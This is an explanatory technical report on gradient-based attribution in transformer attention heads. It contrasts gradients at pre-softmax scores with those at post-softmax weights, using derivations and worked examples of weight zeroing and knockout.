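# Gradient attribution in attention: differentiating at the attention weights or at the attention scores

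## What are attention scores and attention weights, and what does attributing to them mean?

Attention moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words) in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Each layer has many units, called attention heads, that do this. When processing a token, a head computes an attention score for every token it can draw on, converts the scores into attention weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to mix information from those tokens. To find out which tokens a model relied on, researchers often look inside the heads, and one common tool is the gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes as an internal number changes. They can take the gradient at the weights or at the scores, and the two choices often give the same token different amounts of credit, sometimes with opposite signs.

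### One query through one head

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and scaled dot-product attention. For each token, an attention head multiplies the token's current internal vector by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. At each token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all available tokens, and the comparison determines how much of each available token's value it passes on.

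As a made-up example, suppose a text has three tokens and the head is computing its output at the last one, whose query is $q = (1, 2, 0, 1)$.

| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (1, 3) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, −1) |

A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so for token 1 it is 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 4. The head then divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, here √4 = 2:

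$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With the 64-entry keys that Vaswani and colleagues used, undivided dot products would typically have a magnitude of around 8. The softmax exponentiates its inputs, and $e^8$ is almost 3,000. They suspected that inputs this large push the softmax into regions where its gradients are extremely small. Such small gradients matter for explanation as well as for training.

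Next comes the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$A_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The exponentials of the three tokens' scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They sum to 11.11, and dividing each by this sum gives the weights in the table. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores would leave every weight unchanged. Language models that predict text from left to right hide later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those tokens get a weight of exactly zero.

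Because the weights must sum to one, a head cannot lower them all at once, even when no token is relevant, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) uses this constraint to explain why, when nothing in the context matches the query, the surplus weight collects on a few particular tokens, often the first ones in the text. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a first token that holds half the weight in a 160-token context has about eighty times what it would get if the weight were spread evenly. A large weight is therefore weak evidence that a token mattered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also reviews earlier work in which quite different sets of weights led to nearly the same predictions. These problems are a large part of why people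 use gradients instead of just reading off the weights.

The last step is the weighted sum of the value vectors,

$$o = \sum_j A_j v_j = 0.665\,(2,0) + 0.245\,(1,3) + 0.090\,(0,-1) \approx (1.58,\ 0.64).$$

One more learned matrix maps this output back to the model's full width, and the layer adds the result to the token's internal vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that where the head takes information from is separable from what it takes and how it writes it. Queries and keys determine the first, while the values and the output matrix determine the second. A token can thus affect the output through its key, which affects the weights, and through its value, which the weights multiply.

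### Two variables that share a name

Names for these numbers vary across the literature. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call the input of the softmax "attention scores" and its output "attention weights". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, also place the scores before the softmax. In TransformerLens, a common library for interpretability research, *transformer_lens.components.attention* likewise uses the name attn_scores for the dot product immediately before the softmax.

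Other papers use "attention scores" for the softmax output. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) both use the term for numbers that ordinarily add up to one. In *Self-Adjust Softmax*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe the softmax output as a weight that "represents the attention score" and call the input "pre-softmax attention scores". Elhage and colleagues call the weights the "attention pattern", and *RCStat* (2025) calls the scores "pre-softmax attention logits". Symbols vary too. Edin and colleagues write *a* for scores and *s* for weights, nearly the reverse of the letters above. In most cases, readers can identify softmax outputs by checking that the numbers in a row are all positive and sum to one.

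Someone who takes "attention score" in the wrong sense will implement a different method, which can change the results. In the experiments of *RCStat*, choosing the most informative heads by a statistic of the pre-softmax numbers gave more accurate attribution than choosing them by the same statistic of the post-softmax numbers.

In this report, an *attention score* ($s_j$) is the scaled dot product before the softmax, and an *attention weight* ($A_j$) is the corresponding value after it. A *row* is the full set of scores, or of weights, for one query in one head. Attribution papers often call their results "attribution scores", but we call them *credit* to avoid confusion with attention scores.

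### Gradients as a measure of credit

Attribution divides responsibility for one prediction among parts of the input or parts of the model. The quantity being explained must be a single number, called the *target* $L$. For a language model, $L$ is often the logit of the predicted token, the raw value the model assigns to that token before converting its values into probabilities.

The derivative of $L$ with respect to some quantity is the slope of $L$ in that quantity. If raising the quantity by 0.01 raises $L$ by 0.02, the derivative is about 2. A gradient is a list of such derivatives, one for each quantity. Training uses gradients of an error measure to adjust the model's parameters. Attribution keeps the parameters fixed and uses gradients of the target to find which quantities the prediction is sensitive to.

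Gradient attribution takes less computation than perturbing features one at a time. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) explain that perturbation needs at least one run of the model per feature, whereas one or a few forward and backward passes give the gradients for all features. They also note that researchers apply the same techniques to input features and to internal components. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes roughly half a billion attention weights on a text of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to perturb one at a time.

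A derivative alone is a poor measure of contribution, however, because it doesn't account for how large the quantity is. Take $L = 3x + 0.5y$ at $x = 0.1$ and $y = 4$. The derivative is 3 for $x$ and 0.5 for $y$, but $x$ contributes only 0.3 of the total of 2.3, while $y$ contributes 2.0. Multiplying each derivative by the current value gives exactly these contributions, which is the usual reason for using the product. It is called *gradient × input*, or gradient times activation when the quantity is inside the network. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a more formal reason: on a linear model, any attribution method that satisfies the common axioms of completeness, sensitivity and linearity must equal gradient × input.

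Neural networks are not linear, so for them the product is an approximation. Sarpong and Commey describe it as the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around zero and say that the credits add up fully only when the function is linear. They also describe a failure that will be important for the softmax, which is that where a function is locally flat, its gradient is close to zero even if the feature has a large effect. For example, let $L$ be the smaller of $x$ and 1, and let $x$ be 3. Small changes in $x$ don't change $L$, so the derivative and the product are both 0, yet setting $x$ to 0 would reduce $L$ from 1 to 0.

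Multiplying the gradient by the current value also treats zero as the point of comparison. This is natural for an attention weight, since the head copies nothing from a token whose weight is zero. It makes little sense for a score, because a token with a score of 0 can still receive weight, as token 3 in the example does (9%). Adding a constant to every score also changes nothing in the model, so the product of score and gradient would depend on an arbitrary offset.

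### When is an explanation faithful?

An explanation can look sensible to a human reader and still misdescribe the model. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, separates *plausible* explanations, which seem reasonable to people, from *faithful* ones, which capture what the model actually does. Researchers cannot inspect faithfulness directly, so they change something and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out three standard tests of this kind:

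- *Comprehensiveness* deletes the tokens that the explanation marks as important and measures the drop in the probability of the predicted class. A large drop counts in the explanation's favour.
- *Sufficiency* keeps only those tokens and deletes the rest. Here a small drop is better.
- *Infidelity* uses the credits as a forecast. It perturbs the input by some amount $I$, predicts the change in output as the sum of each credit times the perturbation of its feature, and averages the squared error of that prediction over many perturbations. Lower is better.

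The tests can disagree. A classifier might label a film review negative because of two words, "dreadful" and "boring", either of which would be enough. An explanation that names only "dreadful" does very well on sufficiency, because that word alone preserves the verdict. But it fails on comprehensiveness, because deleting "dreadful" leaves "boring", which also preserves the verdict. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of the three tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Choosing a test therefore means taking a view on what an explanation should tell us, and winning on one test doesn't make a method "the faithful one". Edin and colleagues use both comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare gradient methods.

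The same logic works inside the network, where a researcher overwrites an internal number, runs the rest of the computation and compares the new output with what the attribution predicted. In an attention head, the researcher might set one weight to zero, or remove one token's score so that the softmax redistributes that token's weight among the others. An attribution can predict the effect of one of these changes well and the other badly.

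### Two places to read the gradient

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, starts at the target and works backwards through the model, applying the chain rule at each operation. *Rethinking Dense Linear Transformations* (2025) writes out the steps for an attention head. The dot product of the gradient at the head's output $o$ with each value vector gives a derivative for each weight. The algorithm then passes these derivatives back through the softmax to get a derivative for each score, and continues to the queries and keys.

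For simplicity, let the target in the example be the sum of the output's two entries, so that $L = 2.219$ and the gradient arriving at the output is $(1, 1)$. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $A_j$, the *weight gradient* $g_j$, is then the sum of the entries of $v_j$, which is 2 for token 1, 4 for token 2 and −1 for token 3.

A weight gradient gives the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, which the softmax never allows because its outputs must sum to one. Backpropagation can still compute this gradient because it reaches the weighted sum before the softmax, and the weighted sum is defined for any three weights, whatever their total. A rectangle with a fixed perimeter is similar. If its sides are 7 and 3, the derivative of its area with respect to the long side is 3, which is the correct rate of change when the short side stays fixed. But with a fixed perimeter,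 lengthening the long side to 7.1 shortens the other to 2.9, and the area falls from 21 to 20.59.

In the head, raising $A_1$ by 0.1 while leaving the other weights alone increases $L$ from 2.219 to 2.419, as $g_1 = 2$ predicts. The new row sums to 1.1, so no set of scores could have produced it, although a researcher can impose it by overwriting the weight. Raising the score $s_1$ by 0.1 instead changes the weights to 0.687, 0.229 and 0.084, and $L$ drops to 2.205. It drops because most of the weight token 1 gains comes from token 2, whose value supports the target twice as strongly. The *score gradient*, the derivative of $L$ with respect to $s_j$, includes this redistribution because computing it requires differentiating through the softmax.

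| Token | Weight $A_j$ | Weight gradient $g_j$ | Attention times gradient $A_j g_j$ | Score gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 2 | 1.33 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.090 | −1 | −0.09 | −0.29 |

Token 1 has the largest weight and, by attention times gradient, the most credit of the three, but its credit is negative when we differentiate at the scores. Each figure is either an exact derivative of the same target in the same head or such a derivative multiplied by one other number, so checking the arithmetic won't tell us which should count as the token's credit.

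## How does the gradient at a score differ from the gradient at a weight?

Raising one attention score changes every weight in its row, which is why token 1 lost its credit in the example above. The derivative of the softmax gives the size of each change. Combining those changes with the weight gradients gives a short formula for the score gradient, which explains most of the differences between the two kinds of credit.

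### Differentiating through the softmax

Write the weight of token $k$ as $A_k = e^{s_k}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials in the row. Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, differentiates this with the quotient rule. If the score that changes is the token's own, the numerator and $Z$ both grow at the rate $e^{s_j}$:

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s_j} = \frac{e^{s_j} Z - e^{s_j} e^{s_j}}{Z^2} = A_j(1 - A_j)$$

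If the score belongs to a different token, the numerator stays the same and only $Z$ grows:

$$\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial s_j} = -\frac{e^{s_k} e^{s_j}}{Z^2} = -A_k A_j$$

Token $j$ therefore gains weight at the rate $A_j(1 - A_j)$, and every other token loses weight in proportion to its own weight. The losses add up to $A_j$ times the sum of the other weights, which is again $A_j(1 - A_j)$, so the row still sums to one.

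The target depends on $s_j$ through all the weights in the row. The chain rule multiplies each weight's change by its weight gradient and adds up the results:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = g_j A_j (1 - A_j) - \sum_{k \neq j} g_k A_k A_j = A_j \Big( g_j - \sum_k A_k g_k \Big) = A_j (g_j - \bar g)$$

The middle step moves the term $-A_j^2 g_j$ into the sum, which then runs over the whole row. The sum $\bar g$ is the *mean gradient*, the average of the row's weight gradients with the attention weights as the weighting. In the earlier example it was 2.219. Token 1 had a weight gradient of 2, slightly below that average, so its score gradient was 0.665 × (2 − 2.219) ≈ −0.15. (Litman's version has an extra factor of $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, because it differentiates with respect to the dot product before the scaling.)

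Edin and colleagues arrive at the same quantity in a pairwise form, by replacing $1 - A_j$ with the sum of the other weights:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_k A_k (g_j - g_k)$$

Each term in this sum is the effect on the target of moving weight from token $k$ to token $j$, which happens when $s_j$ rises. Each unit of weight moved adds $g_j$ to the target and subtracts $g_k$.

### Three tokens competing for one unit of attention

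If a row has attention weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the gradients at those weights are 4, 3 and 1, the weighted mean gradient is 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 3.1.

| Token | Weight $A_j$ | Weight gradient $g_j$ | Attention times gradient $A_j g_j$ | $g_j - \bar g$ | Score gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −2.1 | −0.42 |

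All three weight gradients are positive, so attention times gradient gives every token positive credit. At the scores, only token 1 keeps it.

To see why token 2's gradient changes sign, suppose its score rises by 0.1. To first order, its weight rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021, which adds 0.063 to the target. Token 1's weight falls by 0.015, which lowers the target by 0.060, and token 3's weight falls by 0.006, which lowers it by 0.006. The target therefore falls by 0.003 overall. Token 2 has a weight gradient of 3, but the weight it gains comes from tokens 1 and 3, where the average gradient per unit of weight moved is 3.14. That average is above 3 because five sevenths of the weight comes from token 1, whose gradient is 4.

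The sign of a token's score gradient depends on the other tokens in the row. If token 1's weight gradient were 3.5 instead of 4, token 2 would have the same weight, value vector and attention times gradient of 0.9, but the mean gradient would be 2.85 and token 2's score gradient would be +0.045. A token whose content works against the target has a negative weight gradient, but its score gradient is still positive if the other tokens' weight gradients are even lower on average.

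Litman describes a row as distributing one unit of "attention mass" across the keys. Attention times gradient measures what each token's share of that unit contributes, without subtracting what the same share would have contributed on other tokens. In that sense it is misleading for tokens that compete for attention. More attention to token 2 would weaken the prediction, despite its value of 0.9. The score gradient gives the correct direction for small changes in the score, but removing a token altogether is a much larger change and needs its own analysis.

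### What the credits in a row add up to

In the pairwise form, whatever one token gains from another, the other loses. Token 1 gains 0.15 from token 2 and 0.30 from token 3, and token 2 gains 0.12 from token 3, so token 2's total is 0.12 − 0.15 = −0.03. These gains and losses cancel over the whole row, so the score gradients in a row always sum to zero. Unless all the weight gradients are equal, at least one token must have a negative score gradient, however strongly every token supports the target. Summing a head's score gradients can't measure its importance, because the total is zero for every head. Summing their absolute values or squares avoids the cancellation.

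The gradients at the scores in a row sum to zero because adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Many transformers learn a bias vector that is added to every key, and in plain dot-product attention this adds the same amount to every score in a row. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved that the key bias has no effect on the output. They also replaced the trained key biases of RoBERTa-large, a language model for text classification and similar tasks, with random numbers between −5 and 5. Accuracy on three classification tasks stayed the same to four decimal places.

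Attention times gradient has a different total. Let $u$ be the gradient of the target at the head's output $o$. Each weight gradient is the dot product $u \cdot v_j$, and so

$$\sum_j A_j g_j = u \cdot \sum_j A_j v_j = u \cdot o = \bar g$$

The total is the mean gradient, which equals the head's output projected on the target's gradient. Gradient × activation, a first-order method, assigns the same amount of credit to the head as a whole, so attention times gradient divides all of that credit among the tokens. In the example, it divides 3.1 into 2.0, 0.9 and 0.2.

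FlashAttention, a widely used algorithm that computes exact attention in blocks without storing the full matrix of weights, uses this identity during training. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) describes how the backward pass keeps one number per row, the dot product $u \cdot o$, and subtracts it from each weight gradient when computing the score gradients. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) calls this number the "row-centering statistic". *TurboPairFormer* (2026), which speeds up attention in protein-folding models, notes that a program that has kept the head's output can compute this number before it goes through the keys. FlashAttention never stores the weight gradients or the score gradients as complete matrices, so a researcher who wants either has to recompute them or use an implementation that keeps them.

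Replacing $\bar g$ with $u \cdot o$ also gives the score gradient a geometric form:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = A_j\, u \cdot (v_j - o)$$

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses this expression to pass credit back to queries and keys. A token gets positive credit if its value vector has a larger component in the target's direction than the head's current output does.

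### The arbitrary zero point of weight gradients

The gradient at a score depends on how far the corresponding weight gradient is from the row's average, so adding 10 to every weight gradient would leave the score gradients unchanged but would change attention times gradient a great deal. This is a problem because the overall level of the weight gradients depends not only on the model but also on how someone chose to write it down.

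Many models add a learned bias vector $b$ to every value vector. Call the rest of the value vector $w_j$, so that $v_j = w_j + b$. Since the weights sum to one, the head passes on exactly one copy of $b$, whatever the weights are:

$$\sum_j A_j (w_j + b) = \sum_j A_j w_j + b$$

Namazifar and colleagues prove this too. A programmer can therefore remove $b$ from the value vectors and add it after the weighted sum without changing the model's outputs. The TransformerLens library makes this change by default. According to its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, it multiplies each head's value bias by the head's output matrix and adds the result to the layer's output bias. The stated reason is that a constant contribution makes the effect of individual heads harder to interpret.

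Before the move, token $j$'s weight gradient is $u \cdot w_j + u \cdot b$, and afterwards it is $u \cdot w_j$. The gradient $u$ is the same in both cases because everything after the head receives the same numbers. The move therefore lowers every weight gradient in the row by the same constant, $c = u \cdot b$. It also lowers the mean gradient by $c$, so $g_j - \bar g$ and the score gradient do not change. Attention times gradient falls by $A_j c$, which differs from token to token.

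Here is the three-token row again, for several values of the constant that the move removes.

| $c$ | Weight gradients after the move | Attention times gradient | Tokens with positive credit | Score gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 3, 1 | 2.0, 0.9, 0.2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.45, −0.03, −0.42 |
| 2 | 2, 1, −1 | 1.0, 0.3, −0.2 | 1, 2 | 0.45, −0.03, −0.42 |
| 3.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −2.5 | 0.25, −0.15, −0.5 | 1 | 0.45, −0.03, −0.42 |
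| 5 | −1, −2, −4 | −0.5, −0.6, −0.8 | none | 0.45, −0.03, −0.42 |

Some heat-map methods set negative products to zero before they combine heads. In this row, such a method could keep anywhere from zero to three tokens, even though the model's function and the text stay the same. How often this would change a real heat map is an empirical question that depends on how large $u \cdot b$ is compared with the differences between the weight gradients.

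A model without explicit value biases can have the same problem. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step that usually comes before attention, often adds a bias to every token's vector, which the value matrix turns into a constant part of every value vector. TransformerLens also folds that part into the value biases, creating them for models such as GPT-Neo that have none.

In the extreme case, all the value vectors are identical, so the head's output is the same no matter where it attends. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026), a study of 1,000-layer diffusion transformers, proves that the score gradients are then exactly zero. The weight gradients all equal the same constant, so attention times gradient returns the attention weights multiplied by that constant. A researcher would see a normal-looking attention map from a head whose choice of tokens made no difference.

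Both versions of the weight gradient are correct. The original and rewritten models agree on every row of weights that sums to one, but can disagree on other rows. Changing one weight while holding the others fixed always produces a row that doesn't sum to one, so the two gradients can differ.

All of this requires the weights on real tokens to sum to one, which they don't in some models. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, OpenAI's GPT-OSS gives each head an extra learned score, called a sink, which is included in the softmax. The model then discards the sink's weight without rescaling the others. *Affine-Scaled Attention* traces the idea to an earlier proposal that adds 1 to the softmax denominator. The formulas above still work if we count the sink as an extra token whose value vector and weight gradient are zero. However, the score gradients of the real tokens no longer sum to zero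 without the sink's. A value bias also can't move to the output, because the amount of $b$ the head passes on now varies with the sink's weight.

A sink can reverse the sign of a token's score gradient. Suppose a sink takes 20% of the weight in the example, leaving 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16 for the three tokens. The sum of $A_k g_k$ falls to 2.48, and token 2's score gradient becomes 0.24 × (3 − 2.48) ≈ +0.12. The sign changes because some of the weight that token 2 gains when its score rises now comes from the sink, where it contributed nothing.

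### The gradient as an advantage

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, interpret the difference $g_j - \bar g$ as an *advantage*. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is its reward minus the average reward under the current action probabilities. In attention, the tokens are the actions and the attention weights are the probabilities. A training step then changes each score in proportion to the token's weight times its advantage.

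Agarwal and colleagues differentiate a loss, which training reduces, so a positive derivative belongs to a token that makes the prediction worse. They put a minus sign in front of the difference $g_j - \bar g$ so that a positive advantage means a helpful token. When the target is a logit, $g_j - \bar g$ is already the advantage.

In the three-token example, a training step to raise the target would slightly lower the score of token 2, even though attention times gradient gives that token 0.9. Agarwal and colleagues show that the update to a value vector is instead proportional to $A_j u$, with no average subtracted. The update to a score depends on how the token compares with the rest of the row, while the update to a value vector depends on the error signals of the queries that attend to it, each scaled by the attention it receives. According to their analysis, the two updates reinforce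 each other. Attention shifts towards values that help a query more than average, and those values then move in the direction that helps the queries attending to them.

Litman derives the same formula and identifies it with REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm, with the average reward subtracted as a baseline. The algebra matches exactly, but Litman's description of the subtraction as variance reduction fits attention less well. In REINFORCE, the baseline reduces the noise from sampling actions at random. Attention sums over every token in the row, so it has no sampling noise to reduce, and the average appears only because the weights have to sum to one. Still, adding a constant to all rewards leaves the expected REINFORCE update unchanged for the same reason that moving a value bias leaves the score gradients unchanged.

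### What a token's content contributes

The weight gradient is still valid for measuring what a token's content contributes, given the weights that the head has assigned. Competition between tokens doesn't matter for that purpose. In the example, token 2's content accounts for 0.9 of the 3.1 that the head contributes to the target, even though attending more to token 2 would lower the target.

The value vectors provide the best argument for this reading. For one query, the gradient of the target at $v_j$ is $A_j u$. Multiplying it by $v_j$, as gradient × input does, gives

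$$A_j\, u \cdot v_j = A_j g_j$$

So attention times gradient is also the ordinary gradient × input credit of the value vector. This answers the objection that the weight gradient describes a row the softmax could never produce, because scaling the value vector gives the same number while the weights stay fixed, so the row sums to one. The credit still depends on the value bias, because changing the bias changes which content counts as zero. Anyone comparing tokens by content should therefore decide whether to include a part shared by all of them in the credit, and report that choice.

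Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, provide some experimental support for measuring content in this way. Their credit has the same structure but needs no target. They apply the head's output matrix to each weighted value vector $A_j v_j$, take the dot product of the result with the attention output, and divide by that output's squared length, so that the credits sum to one. They tested this credit on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by setting the value vectors of the top-rated tokens to zero in every layer and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. For every model, dataset and removal rate they tried, removing the tokens rated highest by their credit worsened prediction more than removing those rated highest by raw attention weights, or by attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector. They did not remove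 attention sinks in these tests.

Part of this result follows from the choice of test. Setting a value vector to zero removes a token's content without giving its weight to other tokens in that layer, which is the kind of change that weight-level credit describes. The experiment shows that the direction of the value vector matters, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared their measure only with others based on attention weights, not with score gradients.

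Jantsch and colleagues combine credit sent to the values, queries and keys instead of choosing between the two quantities. Their method holds the attention weights constant when sending credit to the value vectors, and sends credit to the queries and keys in proportion to $A_j\, u \cdot (v_j - o)$. The coefficients that combine these three routes sum to one.

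## What intervention does each attribution predict?

In the three-token row of the previous section, attention times gradient gives token 2 a credit of 0.9. We can read this as a prediction that the target will fall by 0.9 if we remove the token. The prediction is right for *weight zeroing*, which sets $A_j$ to zero and leaves the other weights as they are. It is wrong for *knockout*, which sets $s_j$ to minus infinity, so that the softmax shares the removed weight among the other tokens. Attention times gradient predicts the effect of weight zeroing, while the score gradient divided by $1 - A_j$ predicts the effect of knockout.

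### Zeroing a weight

The head's output $o$ is the sum of the terms $A_k v_k$, and weight zeroing takes out one of them, so the output becomes $o - A_j v_j$. With $u$ again standing for the gradient of the target at the output, the drop in the target is, to first order,

$$L - L_{\text{zeroed}} \approx u \cdot A_j v_j = A_j g_j$$

The other tokens don't appear in this formula. It is approximate only because the slope $u$ of the rest of the network may change as the head's output changes. If the target is a linear function of that output, the formula is exact.

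Setting the value vector $v_j$ to zero removes the same term, so for a single query, zeroing the value and zeroing the weight have the same effect. But zeroing the value affects every query that attends to token $j$, whereas zeroing a weight affects only one row. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) uses value zeroing as an attribution method. For a pair of tokens in one layer, the method zeroes the first token's value vector in every head, recomputes the second token's vector at the end of the layer, and measures the cosine distance between the old and new versions. It zeroes only the value because, according to the paper, removing the token's whole vector would also change queries and keys. That would change the attention pattern, so the experiment would no longer describe the original one.

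The paper tested value zeroing on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", with the verb hidden. To choose "do" over "does", the language model BERT has to use the word "pictures". Value zeroing gave such cue words more credit than the other layer-by-layer measures did, while raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. But value zeroing measures a cosine distance, which has no sign, so it can't distinguish a token that supports a prediction from one that works against it.

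The value bias makes weight zeroing ambiguous, just as it does the attribution. Zeroing a weight removes the token's share of the bias only if the model keeps the bias inside the value vectors. The same experiment on two equivalent copies of a model could therefore produce different drops, and attention times gradient would correctly predict both.

### Removing a score

Knockout gives token $j$ an exponential of zero. The softmax denominator $Z$ loses the term $e^{s_j}$, which equals $A_j Z$, and shrinks to $(1 - A_j)Z$. Every other weight therefore grows from $A_k$ to $A_k / (1 - A_j)$, and the head's output becomes

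$$o_{\setminus j} = \frac{o - A_j v_j}{1 - A_j}$$

Subtracting this from the original output gives

$$o - o_{\setminus j} = \frac{A_j (v_j - o)}{1 - A_j}$$

The last step is to take the dot product with $u$, using $u \cdot v_j = g_j$ and $u \cdot o = \bar g$:

$$L - L_{\text{knockout}} \approx \frac{A_j (g_j - \bar g)}{1 - A_j}$$

The numerator is the score gradient, so to first order the score gradient always has the right sign for a knockout but is only $1 - A_j$ times the size of the true effect. The difference is minor for a token with 10% of the attention weight, but for a token with half the weight the true effect is twice the score gradient.

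The first-order formula can handle a score that falls to minus infinity because its derivation computes the new weights exactly and uses a linear approximation only for the part of the network after the head. Extrapolating linearly along the score would mean multiplying a derivative by an infinite change, which gives nothing useful.

The row with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and weight gradients 4, 3 and 1 provides a check on both formulas if the target is linear in the head's output. The head initially contributes 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.1 to the target. Knocking out token 1 leaves weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the other two tokens, so the contribution falls by 0.90 to 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. The formula gives the same drop, 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.90.

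| Token removed | Target after weight zeroing | Drop | Target after knockout | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 3.14 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 3.63 | −0.53 |

Zeroing the attention weight of any of the three tokens lowers the target. Knocking out token 2 or token 3 raises it, because the removed token's weight moves to the other tokens, which on average contribute more to the target per unit of weight.

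The gap between the two drops is $A_j$ times the average weight gradient of the other tokens, which is what the removed weight contributes when it is reassigned to them. For token 2, the gap is 0.3 × 3.14 ≈ 0.94. The two removals give nearly the same drop when the token has little weight or when the other tokens' contributions average to about zero. They differ most when the token has a lot of weight and the others, on average, strongly raise or lower the target.

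We can also compare the removals by keeping the weights fixed and finding which replacement for the token's value vector would produce the same output as each removal.

| Replacement for $v_j$ | Drop in the target | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| The zero vector | $A_j g_j$ | Weight zeroing |
| The head's current output $o$ | $A_j (g_j - \bar g)$ | The plain score gradient |
| The weighted average of the other tokens' values | $A_j (g_j - \bar g)/(1 - A_j)$ | Knockout |

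Knockout therefore has the same effect as replacing the token's value vector with the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. Whether that counts as "removing" the token depends on what the researcher wants to know.

Some interventions on the scores match neither formula. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, explain a prediction by multiplying all the scores that point to a token by a small factor, in every head and layer, and measuring how much worse the model predicts the target. They leave the value vectors alone to avoid feeding the model unfamiliar inputs. In their example, the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" leads to "fries", and suppressing "burgers" raises the model's error on "fries" from 1.72 to 14.2. (They also suppress groups of similar tokens together, because suppressing one often fails when others carry the same information.)

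Their usual factor is 0.1, which moves a score towards zero, but a score of zero doesn't mean no attention. In a row with scores 2, 1 and 0, shrinking the first score to 0.2 lowers its weight from 0.67 to 0.25, as intended. Subtracting 4 from all three original scores leaves the weights unchanged, but multiplying the first score by 0.1 then changes it from −2 to −0.2 and raises its weight from 0.67 to 0.92. To first order, the predicted effect of this intervention is proportional to $s_j A_j (g_j - \bar g)$, which is gradient × input at the score and so depends on the same arbitrary offset.

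### Removing several tokens at once

Often the question concerns a set of tokens, such as everything in an image or a quoted passage. Let $R$ be the set and $A_R$ the total weight on it. Zeroing the weights removes all of the set's terms from the output, so the drop is the sum of the individual drops:

$$L - L_{\text{zeroed}} \approx \sum_{j \in R} A_j g_j$$

Under knockout, the softmax denominator shrinks to $(1 - A_R)Z$ and every remaining weight grows by the factor $1/(1 - A_R)$. The same steps as before give

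$$L - L_{\text{knockout}} \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} A_j (g_j - \bar g)}{1 - A_R}$$

*WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and uses it to rank attention heads. The paper shows that the formula also equals the original mean gradient minus the mean gradient of the remaining tokens.

Knockout effects aren't additive. In the example, removing tokens 1 and 2 together leaves all the weight on token 3 and lowers the target from 3.1 to 1, a drop of 2.1, while the separate knockouts predict a drop of only 0.86. When token 1 is present, token 2 slightly lowers the target, because its weight would raise the target more on token 1. Without token 1, the mean gradient of the row falls to 2.2, and token 2, whose gradient is 3, raises the target instead. The formula for $R$ includes this change, but a list of credits for single tokens can't. The knockout effect of removing the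 whole row is undefined, because the softmax has no tokens left to share the weight among and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Weight zeroing is still defined there, and its effect is the full 3.1.

### Ranking heads by predicted knockout

In *WISH*, Wahba and colleagues study which attention heads in a vision-language model draw on the image when the model writes a given word about it. The model turns the image into tokens that its heads can attend to alongside the text. Measuring each head's use of the image directly would take a separate knockout for each of more than a thousand heads.

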